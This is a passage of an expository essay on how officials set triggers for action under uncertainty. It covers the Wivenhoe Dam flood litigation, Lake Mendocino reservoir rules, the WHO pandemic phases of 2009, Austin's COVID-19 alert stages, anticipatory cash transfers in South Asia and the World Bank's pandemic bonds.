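The Commission could not tell from the releases which strategy the engineers were using, because rates up to 1,900 m³/s were consistent with W1, W3 or no strategy at all. It called the releases "intractably neutral". It is therefore unclear whether choosing the right strategy on Saturday would have released more water. A consultant hired by the Commission judged that the engineers had come close to the best possible flood reduction, according to the peer-reviewed case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*. The Commission thought that with hindsight they might have released more on Sunday afternoon. The same case study cites estimates that Wivenhoe and Somerset, a smaller dam upstream,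 reduced the depth of the flood in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 metres. The inquiry referred the engineers to the Crime and Misconduct Commission over their reports and testimony, and that commission cleared them in August 2012.

### The class action and the appeal

In 2014 Rodriguez & Sons, the owner of a flooded sporting goods shop in Brisbane, sued on behalf of about 6,500 people and businesses. It sued all the engineers' employers, which were Seqwater (which employed two of them), the state-owned company SunWater (which employed the senior engineer) and the State of Queensland. It argued that the engineers should have made large releases before the heaviest rain arrived, and that the manual had required them to do so.

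The trial began in December 2017, and Justice Beech-Jones found for the flood victims in November 2019. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), he held that the manual required engineers to use forecasts in choosing a strategy and setting releases, and to put protecting the city ahead of keeping bridges open. He rejected the defence that they had made reasonable mistakes in the heat of the moment, and called their errors "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted". The plaintiff's expert simulated other ways of running the dam, and the shop stayed dry in the simulation that started earliest. Between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at Moggill had come from the dam. This is compatible with the finding that the dams made the flood shallower, because a reservoir can hold back much of a flood and still let a great deal through. The judge put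 half the liability on Seqwater, 30% on SunWater and 20% on the State.

The State did not appeal. SunWater appealed at first, but in February 2021 it and the State agreed to pay A$440 million. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, which left Seqwater as the only appellant, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Maurice Blackburn.

Seqwater won its appeal in September 2021, but lost on the question that had started the argument. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal agreed that predictions had to include forecast rain as well as rain on the ground. The appeal was decided largely on how predictions should treat releases. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring engineers to predict the lake level as if they would release no water. The appeal judges found no such requirement, and thought it reasonable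 for engineers to take account of the water they were releasing. In the calculation above, the predicted level is 70 metres without releases and 67.5 metres with them. The findings of breach for 6 to 9 January all rested on the no-release assumption, and without it the evidence did not show that a competent engineer had to release more water.

The second ground was the legal standard. Queensland law protects public authorities from liability unless their conduct is so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The trial judge had held that this protection did not apply to Seqwater. The appeal judges held that it did, and that departing from the manual would not by itself remove it. They also gave weight to the fact that Seqwater's two engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater, which had already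 settled.

The court also treated the manual as engineers' working guidance, not as a legal text with one correct meaning, and asked whether the engineers had acted on a reasonable understanding of it. This is fair to people who have to read a confusing document in the middle of a flood. But the vaguer a manual is, the more conduct it can excuse, so an operator who writes its own manual has little legal incentive to make the triggers precise. Precision does have some legal value, because a Queensland statute protects a dam owner who follows an approved flood manual honestly and without negligence, and it is much easier to prove that someone followed a precise manual.

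The flood victims took the case to the High Court, where it was still pending in March 2022. Much of the dispute was about what "predicted" meant in the 2009 manual. A sentence in the manual saying whether predictions included forecast rain and planned releases would have removed much of that dispute, though perhaps not the disagreement over how far to trust a poor forecast.

Seqwater has since dropped the four strategies. Its report *February 2022 Flood Event* (2022) shows the rewritten manual in use. As the lake's predicted peak rose from 72.05 to 74.57 metres over 17 hours, the operators raised the target flow at Moggill from 3,500 to 5,200 m³/s in three steps. The old manual had limited the flow at Moggill to 4,000 m³/s until the predicted peak passed 74 metres, and set no limit after that. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam*, a paper comparing the 2009 manual with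 a later revision, found that the main issue was still whether the best available rainfall forecast should guide releases.

### Lake Mendocino: a forecast written into the rule

American dam operators had a clearer rule, which gave more weight to rain that had already fallen than to forecasts. A US Army Corps of Engineers regulation, revised in 2016, lets operators plan with forecasts but tells them to base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable" (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*). Engineers who follow it know which conditions to act on, but they may have to release water to make storage space in a dry winter when no storm is in sight.

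Lake Mendocino, a reservoir behind Coyote Valley Dam in northern California, had this problem. Its 1959 manual, slightly revised in 1986, set how much water the lake could hold at each time of year. If a storm raised the lake above that limit, the operators had to release the water, even if the next storm was weeks away and the region would need the water in summer.

Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) lets operators keep some of it. According to RRFC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, the rule allows them to use a specific forecast, the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecast, to hold up to 11,650 acre-feet in space that the manual otherwise reserves for floods (an acre-foot is about 1.23 megalitres). When a large inflow is forecast, they have to make room again. *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from CW3E, a weather research centre at the Scripps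 Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, describes a version in which the Corps releases water as fast as it safely can whenever the lake is above the forecast-based zone, until storage is back to 80,050 acre-feet. A bolder option would have allowed conditional storage throughout the reservoir, up to 111,000 acre-feet, or three feet below the crest of the emergency spillway.

The cap limits the harm a bad forecast can do. If the forecasters miss a storm, the dam has at most 11,650 acre-feet less room for it than under the old rule. At Wivenhoe, acting on the forecast would have meant flooding bridges and perhaps losing drinking water, and the engineers had no agreed limit on how far to follow it.

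The planners tested the idea before making it permanent. CW3E and its partners began work in 2014. They compared four versions with the existing rule on 16 measures and estimated benefits of $9.4 million a year, with gains in everything they assessed except hydropower, according to PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino*. From 2019 the Corps approved temporary departures from the manual so that operators could try the method on real storms. In April 2026, after a winter with much less rain than the year before, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A Sonoma County water official said it would have held less than 68,000 without FIRO, a difference of at least 16,000 acre-feet, or nearly a quarter more water, as the Ukiah Daily Journal reported in *Less rain, more storage* (2026).

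The agencies signed the revised manual on 22 October 2025, according to Sonoma Water's *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino* (2025). It was the first change to the dam's flood-control schedules in 66 years, and CW3E now lists the arrangement as permanent. Operators at nearby Lake Sonoma still work under a temporary departure, which has added 8% to storage. Sonoma Water hopes to have a new manual there by 2030. The Corps is screening its other dams across the country.

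Lake Mendocino is an easier case than Wivenhoe. The water at stake is about 1% of Wivenhoe's flood space, and most of the benefit comes from keeping water when the forecast is dry. Operators have also not yet had to use the new rule with forecasts as wrong as those for Brisbane in January 2011, when more than twice as much rain fell as the Bureau expected.

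## The WHO pandemic phases of 2009 and the COVID-19 alert stages

Health officials facing a new influenza virus can see how far it has spread long before they can tell how many people it will kill. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase alert scale that tracked only spread. The H1N1 "swine flu" virus reached the top phase in under two months. By the time it proved much milder than planners had feared, governments had ordered vaccine for a more severe pandemic.

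### A scale that measured spread

WHO devised its pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005. The version that applied to swine flu appeared in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* in April 2009, the month the public first heard of the outbreak in Mexico.

| Phase | Trigger | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal flu virus is known to have infected people | Write and rehearse national plans |
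| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people | As phase 1 |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, with no sustained spread between people | As phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified spread between people, enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Contain the virus where it is; get ready elsewhere |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their national plans; others prepare to |
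| 6 | Phase 5, plus a sustained outbreak in a country of another region | As phase 5 |

WHO wanted triggers based on "observable phenomena", and it largely succeeded, since two epidemiologists with the same outbreak reports would usually agree on the phase. But a virus that caused lasting outbreaks in Mexico, the United States and Australia would meet the definition of phase 6 whether it killed one patient in 50 or one in 50,000.

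WHO graded severity on a separate scale, as mild, intermediate or severe. It expected countries to consider severity when deciding on disruptive measures and on who should get vaccines and antiviral drugs first. However, it set no figures for the grades and advised caution in tying national action to a global assessment.

Spread probably looked like a good enough proxy because planners had H5N1 bird flu in mind. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, traces the plans to a decade of worry about that virus. H5N1 killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections but seldom passed from one person to another. Since everyone already knew it was deadly, the only thing left to watch for was spread. H1N1, by contrast, spread easily but killed a small share of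 the people it infected.

### April to June 2009

Mexico registered almost 2,000 cases in March and April, and early reports described severe illness in young, healthy people. WHO raised its alert from phase 3 to phase 5 in the last week of April, consulting only some members of its expert Emergency Committee about the move from 4 to 5. The virus had reached several countries within days. Fineberg's committee concluded that containment, the main action of phase 4, was never really feasible, so the trigger gave no usable lead time.

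WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6 on 11 June. By then, according to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of qualitative research, WHO thought the disease about as severe as seasonal flu, except that it seemed to hit healthy young people harder. It also feared the virus might mutate. Data from Mexican hospitals were worrying too. Of 899 patients admitted up to 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

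Phases 5 and 6 called on countries to carry out their national plans, some of which included vaccine contracts that took effect only when a pandemic began. Governments sign these contracts in advance because vaccine takes months to produce, and a government that waits to negotiate until the virus arrives has to queue for factory capacity. Solar Daily reported in 2010 that the pandemic declaration had automatically activated such contracts with half a dozen drug companies.

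Phase 6 probably set off less of the buying than that report suggests. Butler points out in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* that the United Kingdom, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large orders weeks before WHO declared phase 6. On 22 May, the United States ordered $649 million of vaccine antigen, the ingredient that provokes immunity, and $283 million of adjuvant, which strengthens the response. WHO had planned to decide on vaccine production separately from any change of phase, so governments that tied their contracts to phase 6 were using a trigger that WHO had designed for something else.

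The cost-loss rule shows what the trigger lacked. Once WHO had declared phase 6, a health minister knew that the chance of a pandemic, *p*, was 1, but knew little about the loss, *L*. In WHO's own table of past pandemics, the 1918 virus killed 2–3% of the people it infected, while those of 1957 and 1968 killed fewer than 0.2%. Suppose that a mild pandemic costs a country 1 unit, a severe one costs 20, and a vaccination campaign costs 2 and averts half the loss. Vaccinating loses money in the mild case and saves 10 units in the severe one. If *q* is the chance that the pandemic is severe, the campaign breaks even when

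0.5 × [20*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 2,

which gives a *q* of about 16%. A minister who thought the chance was 30% in May 2009 would have been right to buy, even though much of the vaccine later went unused. The fault lay in a trigger that came out the same whether *q* was 5% or 50%. A contract that reserved factory capacity at phase 6, and fixed the number of doses once hospital data had come in, would have fitted the problem better.

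### The quarrel over the declaration

By mid-2010 France and Britain were selling surplus vaccine doses and trying to get out of their contracts. Drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion on the vaccines, according to a bank's estimate cited in *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ. Two reports criticized WHO that June. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported an investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The other report came from the health committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the European Union. The committee's rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, called swine flu "a pandemic that never really was". CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* quoted the Council's complaint about wasted public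 resources.

Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that critics accused WHO of dropping severity from the pandemic definition in its guidelines in April 2009, just in time to call swine flu a pandemic, and that WHO denied it. WHO said it had finished the revision in February, before anyone had heard of the new virus. Fineberg's committee agreed that the official definition depended only on spread. But it found that a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and that WHO had altered some of its pages without notice or explanation, which made an innocent correction look like a cover-up.

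The other accusation was that drug companies had influenced the declaration. WHO kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret during the pandemic. When it published them in August 2010, it emerged that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had not thought any of these serious enough to exclude anyone. In a June letter, Chan had written that "at no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

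Fineberg's committee found no evidence of commercial influence. It noted that WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is the opposite of rushing to activate contracts. WHO had convened the committee and its staff had briefed it, so readers may want other evidence. But the committee had access to internal documents and interviewed Flynn and the BMJ's editor. The order dates also support its finding, and Cohen and Carter, who wrote the BMJ article, conceded those dates when Butler put the timeline to them.

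The committee was harder on how WHO had managed its response. It criticised the secrecy, the weak procedures for handling conflicts of interest and the decision to stop routine press conferences after phase 6. It called the phases "needlessly complex", with more stages than different responses. In the table above, six phases lead to three sets of actions. The committee suggested three phases instead. It also wanted WHO to measure severity in every flu season, using figures such as hospital admissions and deaths, so that health officials would have practice and a baseline when the next pandemic came.

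It did not want severity written into the definition of a pandemic. A practical reason for caution was that severity stayed very uncertain through the middle of 2009, well past the point at which countries had to order vaccine. In August, White House advisers published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the middle of that range was about five times the eventual toll. A trigger that required a reliable estimate of severity would have come too late for the vaccine orders.

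### Phases that no longer trigger anything

WHO moved swine flu to the post-pandemic phase on 10 August 2010 (Turner, Doherty and Kelso, *Q&A*, 2010). In June 2013 it replaced its 2009 guidance. One of the main changes was the "uncoupling of national actions from global phases" (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *WHO*, 2013). WHO would still announce a global phase, but each country was to act on its own risk assessment. WHO kept this separation in its 2017 guidance (WHO, 2017).

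The reason was partly geographical. Under the 2009 rules, a phase applied to the whole world, but outbreaks in three countries were enough for phase 6, and most others might not have had a single case by then. WHO (2013) explained that during the alert phase one country might be fully responding to an outbreak while another was still preparing, and that the phases would now take severity into account. WHO later developed a method that grades flu by how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and how much strain it puts on hospitals, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, a paper on Singapore's use of it.

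The change stopped a single global signal from triggering the wrong action in many countries, but it also meant that the phases only described the situation. A country that had relied on WHO's phase as its trigger now had to write its own or go back to deciding case by case.

WHO's newest alert level follows the same approach. The International Health Regulations, under which 196 countries report outbreaks to one another and to WHO, already allowed the director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Rau's IAS, an Indian coaching school, summarises the criteria in its study note *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*. The level applies to a communicable disease that spreads widely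 across countries, overloads health systems, causes significant social and economic disruption and requires rapid international action. A threat to health systems can be enough, as MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported, so WHO need not wait until hospitals are full.

Swine flu would have fared differently under this definition. H1N1 easily met the condition on spread, but in hindsight it would probably have failed the one on health systems in most countries. In May 2009, however, an official could have argued in good faith that the risk was high. The conditions have no numerical thresholds, so two experts with the same data could easily disagree. Such disagreement does limited harm as long as the declaration leads only to recommendations, but it would do more if governments again wrote contracts that took effect on the day of the declaration.

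### Austin counts hospital admissions

Austin, Texas, set up a very different scale for COVID-19 on 13 May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists, health officials, hospital managers and elected officials built it that spring. They first agreed on its purpose, which was to keep the city's hospitals from being overwhelmed and, within that limit, to keep costly restrictions as short as possible.

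They then looked for a measure to use as the trigger. Case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing. Deaths came about three weeks after infection and took longer to report. The number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long each one stayed. New admissions per day had fewer of these problems, so they chose the seven-day average of COVID-19 admissions across the metropolitan area of 2.2 million people. Few places published that figure, and the city had to start collecting it.

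The scale had four stages, blue, yellow, orange and red, ranging from advice on masks and distancing to a shelter-in-place order. The team used hospital data to estimate how far each stage would reduce transmission. In a population with no immunity, one infected person would infect 2.29 others on average in the blue stage, 1.87 in yellow, 1.45 in orange and 1.02 in red. Only red came close to stopping growth, so the thresholds had to trigger it early enough to be effective, but not often.

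To find them, the team simulated the epidemic 300 times for a year ahead, with chance variation in each run, and searched for the set of thresholds that would

minimise the average of (1 × blue days + 10 × yellow days + 100 × orange days + 1,000 × red days),

while keeping intensive care demand within the area's 331 beds in at least 95% of the runs. They chose intensive care because it would run out before ordinary beds did. The weights are a value judgement, not a measurement, and they shape the answer. Since a day in red costs as much as ten in orange, the search accepted long stretches of orange to avoid short ones of red. It put the thresholds at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day for yellow, orange and red. Each stage had to last at least two weeks, so that the city would not flicker between them.

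Yang and colleagues then tested five policies in 300 new simulations, including one modelled on France's alert levels and one on widely cited reopening criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Policy | Signal | Red begins above | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | Daily admissions | 120 | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | Daily admissions | 90 | 65 | 1.7% |
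| Four stages, protecting all hospital beds | Daily admissions | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| France | Share of intensive care beds in use | 60% | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | New cases per 100,000 people | 25 | 42 | 0% |

The French rule led to more days in lockdown than Austin's and far more runs in which the beds ran out. It measures almost exactly what officials want to prevent, but patients in intensive care caught the virus weeks earlier, so by the time 60% of the beds are full, the people who will need the rest are already infected. Under the Harvard rule, the beds never ran out, but the city stayed in red three times as long. The comparison favours Austin's policy because the team tuned it to that city and goal and tested the others on the same model.

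In October 2020 the system faced a harder test than its designers had planned for, when hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds for COVID-19 from 331 to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The team reran the model and lowered the triggers for orange and red. Under the old triggers, the city would have entered red with far fewer beds to spare. City leaders worried that changing the numbers would undermine public trust, so they delayed the announcement until admissions began to climb, then used the weeks before the new trigger was reached to prepare residents for it.

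Austin went to red on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. The city returned to orange on 9 February and yellow on 13 March. By late March its county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston. Yang and colleagues also report that Austin's hospital region spent the fewest days that winter under state-ordered limits on surgery and business of the 22 in the state.

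These results are encouraging, but the people who report them also built the system. Results from one city also can't show how much the stages contributed, because cities differ in their residents' age, wealth and willingness to wear masks. An earlier pilot study by members of the team, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, warned that outbreaks in places such as nursing homes could fill hospitals quickly and trigger a lockdown that the wider city did not need.

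Still, Austin avoided the main fault of the 2009 phases. Its officials agreed on the harm they wanted to prevent and chose a signal that tracked it and gave a few weeks' notice. They also checked the model every week, which is how they caught the missing beds in October. WHO had never settled what phase 6 was meant to protect against, and its scale could not show that the virus was milder than the one in the plans.

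### Reopening without meeting the criteria

Austin's thresholds worked in both directions, so the same number started and ended a stage. On 16 April 2020 the White House published criteria for all 50 states that covered only when to lift lockdowns that governors had already ordered. President Trump promised "clear scientific metrics and benchmarks" that states would have to meet before each step of reopening. A state needed 14 days of falling COVID-19 cases, or 14 days of a falling share of positive tests while testing held steady or grew. It also needed a 14-day fall in reports of flu-like and COVID-like illness, hospitals that could treat everyone without crisis measures, and a strong testing programme for health workers at risk.

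By 4 May, 27 states had loosened their restrictions. KFF, a health policy research group, compared their figures for 13 and 27 April in KFF's *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America*. How many of them qualified depends on how one reads the rule:

- 19 had falling cases, or a falling share of positive tests without a drop in testing, which is what the White House asked for.
- 12 had falling cases and a falling share of positive tests.
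- 9 also kept the share of positive tests at or below 10%, the level that WHO recommended. This was KFF's own count.

Other counts vary as widely. Smith, Forster and Cassidy's *AP analysis* (2020) found on 7 May that 17 states did not appear to meet the 14-day benchmark. Its list of states that were reopening anyway, or about to, included Alabama, Missouri and Oklahoma, which are among KFF's nine successes. The two analyses used different dates, but Smith and colleagues also noted that whether a state passed could depend on the method, because the White House had never specified one. ProPublica, a news organisation, applied five measures drawn from the federal guidelines and found that one state met them all, according to The National Memo's *Only One State Has Met Federal Criteria For Reopening*. CNN counted 16 states with downward trends in mid-May and expected every state to have eased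 restrictions by the holiday weekend at the end of the month, according to KFF Health News' *By Memorial Day, All States Will Have Partially Lifted Restrictions* (2020). All 50 had begun easing them by 20 May, according to Michigan Public (2020).

Much of this happened because the trigger was vague. But on KFF's figures, both cases and the share of positive tests had risen in seven of the 27 states (Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nebraska and Wyoming). These states eased their restrictions even though they did not meet the rule on any reasonable reading. In Nebraska, new cases had risen more than fivefold in two weeks. Its governor, Pete Ricketts, said that case numbers were a poor indicator because they were bound to rise with more testing. That is a fair point in general, and Austin's team had rejected case counts for much the same reason, but it does not explain why the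 share of positive tests in Nebraska had more than doubled.

Better wording would not have stopped these governors. The criteria were not binding, and they allowed local officials to "tailor" them without conditions. When reporters asked Trump about states that had not met them, he said that the governors had "great power" over the decision and that he trusted them. The governors had never agreed to the rule, and they answered to people who wanted to go back to work. More than 33 million Americans had claimed unemployment benefits in seven weeks. Austin's officials faced the same pressure, but they had helped to choose their trigger, and they had made shorter lockdowns part of the goal, so following the rule also served the people who wanted lockdowns to end.

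In Arizona, Governor Doug Ducey announced that the state would start easing restrictions within days, and the health department told a university team modelling the epidemic to pause its work, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *What We're Reading* (2020). The only reopening date the team had found that would not sharply increase cases was the end of May.

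## Money released on a forecast in Bangladesh and by the World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the severe floods of 2019 in Bangladesh, the United Nations' emergency fund approved money 35 days after the water peaked, and the cash reached families about 100 days after the peak. Approval in 35 days is fast for disaster relief, as Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) note in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. Agencies usually measure the damage before they ask for money, so donors, like the American governors of 2020, don't decide in advance.

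In forecast-based funding, which aid agencies also call anticipatory action, donors agree on the trigger and set the money aside before the flood season, so that nobody has to appeal for funds when the river rises.

### Choosing the threshold

Each national Red Cross society writes its own Early Action Protocol (Section 1), and an emergency fund run by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) pays for it. IFRC specialists review each protocol before a committee approves it, according to Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Action by the DREF*. Reviewers of the shorter, simplified protocols also check that the money can reach the national society within the lead time, which is one of the IFRC's *Quality criteria for the Simplified Early Action Protocols*.

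The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) often pays in two steps. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Nepal. The fund releases money for preparations when a seven-day forecast gives a 70% chance that the river will exceed a level it reaches every two years on average. Households get cash only after a further trigger, which requires an alert from Nepal's weather department and either a three-day forecast giving the same 70% chance or a river reading above the government's threshold.

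Planners can choose such numbers by replaying old forecasts. They run the forecasting model on the weather of past years and compare its output with the floods that followed. Suppose the records cover 30 monsoons, six of which brought a flood of the size that worries them. The replay might come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Act when the chance reaches | Activations | Floods caught | In vain | Floods missed |
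|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A planner who sets the trigger at 50% accepts that about two in seven activations will be in vain and that one in six floods will arrive before any money does. With only six floods on record, one more hit or miss would change these proportions considerably, and planners for rare disasters seldom have more data.

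The thresholds also show roughly how many false alarms a programme will accept. If floods follow 70% of the forecasts that give them a 70% chance, Nepal's forecast condition will be wrong about three times in ten at the threshold, and less often above it. Bangladesh's preparation trigger uses 50%, so about half of its alarms at the threshold will be false, but a false alarm at that stage wastes little more than some phone calls and supplies.

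The cost-loss rule favours low thresholds here, because cash sent out for a flood that never comes still goes to poor families. But that money is then unavailable for the next flood. *Financing the Forecast-Based Early Action Protocols* examines the risk that the Red Cross fund will run out, which depends on how often triggers are met and how often several are met at once. For example, a single El Niño can bring drought or floods to several countries in one season.

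Some protocols save money by letting a later forecast cancel the action. Anticipation Hub's *Developing triggers for forecast-based financing* (2022) gives the example of Kenya, where a seven-day flood forecast starts the plan and the national weather service's three-day forecast can stop it. Other protocols reserve the money for rare events, which gives staff little practice. The Viet Nam Red Cross can draw on the fund for heatwaves severe enough to be expected only once in five years. It has decided to act on milder heatwaves too, outside the fund, partly so that its staff keep their skills.

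### Bangladesh, July 2020

The UN tried the method on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh during some of the worst floods in decades. On 4 July 2020, forecasts gave a better than even chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would stay above 100,000 m³/s, a one-in-five-year level, for three consecutive days. This met the readiness trigger, so the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began phoning households on existing lists of vulnerable families to confirm their identities and locations. On 11 July the five-day forecast put the river more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which triggered the release of the cash.

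The first payments, more than half of the total, went out by mobile phone on 14 July, three days after the trigger and three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. Flooding reached most villages later than the gauge, so households had the money an average of seven days before the water peaked where they lived. Each of 23,434 households received 4,500 taka, about $53, or roughly two weeks' food. WFP could hardly have paid so fast without the earlier trigger, which gave it a week to make phone calls.

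Some families on the lists went unpaid because callers could not reach them or because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-money company WFP had time to sign up. These families served as a comparison group. Pople and colleagues interviewed about 9,000 paid and unpaid households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports somewhat different results from their 2021 analysis.

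| Paid households compared with unpaid ones | 2021 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Went a whole day without eating during the flood | 10 points lower (28% of unpaid) | 18 points lower (29% of unpaid) |
| Children ate three meals the day before, three months on | 3 points higher (80% of unpaid) | 4 points higher (80% of unpaid) |
| Adults' diet, three months on | Better | No significant difference |
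| Loss of animals, crops and belongings | Lower | Lower |
| Costly borrowing | Lower | No significant difference |
| Number of steps taken before the flood | No significant difference | 9% higher |

The results differ largely because the team changed its definition of an unpaid household. In 2021 it used what people told interviewers, and in 2026 it used WFP's records of whose account had failed the check, although 12% of those households said they had received WFP money. The benefits for children's meals and for belongings appear under both definitions. The size of the effect on hunger is uncertain because the figure nearly doubled and the later one relies on what 1,441 people remembered five months after the flood.

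Neither analysis is a randomised trial, and nobody had surveyed these families before the flood. In the 2021 comparison, 40% of the paid households lived on unprotected river islands, against 30% of the unpaid. In the 2026 comparison, the paid households had slightly more schooling. Families that keep a phone account working may also be better at getting through a flood, and the survey data could not rule this out. The unpaid families may have felt worse because they saw their neighbours paid, which would exaggerate the payments' effect on life satisfaction.

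The larger limitation is that the study compared $53 before a flood with no payment, so it doesn't show whether the same $53 a month later would have done as well. Pople and colleagues found signs of a gain in children's meals and life satisfaction from each extra day of warning, but neither result stays statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many outcomes at once.

### Trials of early against late

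Christian and colleagues randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either around the time of a flood or at least a month later. The floods came in October 2022 in Nepal and July 2024 in Bangladesh. A few weeks after each flood, when only the early group had been paid, that group scored 2.4% higher on a standard measure of diet, and its share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher. People in the early group were also less anxious and depressed, and more satisfied with their lives. Once the late group had been paid, the differences in diet and mental health mostly disappeared and did not return.

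Christian and colleagues consider this a clear gain because the early group was better off first and no worse off later. That seems right, but it is a gain of some weeks, and the trial found no lasting change in earnings or farming. In Nepal, the early cash started to arrive two days after the peak, so the trial there tested fast relief more than relief in advance. The team had also chosen the recipients in both groups before the flood, so the trial does not measure the main drawback of acting on a forecast, which is less accurate targeting. WFP itself acknowledges that paying before an extreme event can have this effect.

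*Acting before disaster strikes*, by Burke, Balana and Clingain, reports similar results from a randomised evaluation in north-east Nigeria. Households given cash before the flood cut back less on essentials, took more precautions and invested more than those paid after the peak.

A trial in western Mongolia had less favourable results. In the winter of 2020–21, researchers randomly chose herding households to receive cash on a forecast of extreme cold, which kills livestock in large numbers. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) found no significant effect across the whole sample. But about seven months later, households that had started with small herds had more animals, had invested more in them and ate more from their own herds. An effect in only part of a sample is weaker evidence than one in all of it, though one would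 expect $50 or $100 to matter more to poorer families.

RWI's *From forecasts to action* (2026), a note from the German institute that ran the trial, reports that the forecast for that winter gave a medium to very high risk throughout the study region, but the extreme conditions reached only a third of it. Much of the money therefore went to herders who did not face those conditions. But Mogge and colleagues found that the effects of the cash did not depend on how severe the local winter was. This suggests that the cash helped herders because they were poor, whatever the weather. If so, paying out on a false alarm is less wasteful, but the case that the forecast added much is also weaker.

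The same trial tested whether people who expect help stop protecting themselves, a worry that follows from Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. An abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, reports no evidence that the cash reduced demand for livestock insurance. One payment may not be enough to make people expect another.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank wanted the same speed for epidemics. After governments were slow to find money for the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, the Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 as an additional source of funds for the poorest countries (World Bank, 2020). The PEF had a small cash window, which officials could open at their discretion, and an insurance window, which paid out when fixed triggers were met.

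The Bank provided the insurance by selling $320 million of three-year bonds in 2017 and arranging a further $105 million of swaps, contracts that spread the same risk to other investors. Buyers of the bonds received high interest, which donor governments, chiefly Japan and Germany, helped to pay. The riskier class of bond, which covered Ebola, paid about 11 percentage points above the ordinary bank rate. If an outbreak met the conditions, the Bank would pass some or all of the investors' money to poor countries. Otherwise the investors would get it back in July 2020.

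The thresholds varied by disease, but the main conditions were these:

- The outbreak had caused enough confirmed cases and deaths. For Ebola, payments started at 250 deaths.
- It had killed at least 20 people in a second country.
- Twelve weeks had passed since it began.
- Cases were still growing in the countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people before it ended in June 2020, about nine times the number needed for a first payment. But the bonds paid nothing, because they also required 20 deaths in a second country and only a handful of cases crossed into Uganda. The cash window gave Congo about $61 million.

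COVID-19 easily passed the thresholds for cases and deaths. The twelve weeks ended on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a trade news service that covers such bonds. Only the growth-rate condition then remained. Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* reports that this condition was met on 31 March. AIR Worldwide, the risk-modelling firm that checked the figures for the Bank, confirmed this on 17 April. The bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million, the most they could pay for a coronavirus. Investors in the riskier bonds lost all their money, and investors in the other bonds lost a sixth of theirs. The Bank divided the sum among more than 60 countries, about $3 million each, and had transferred all of it by 30 September.

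### The critics and the Bank

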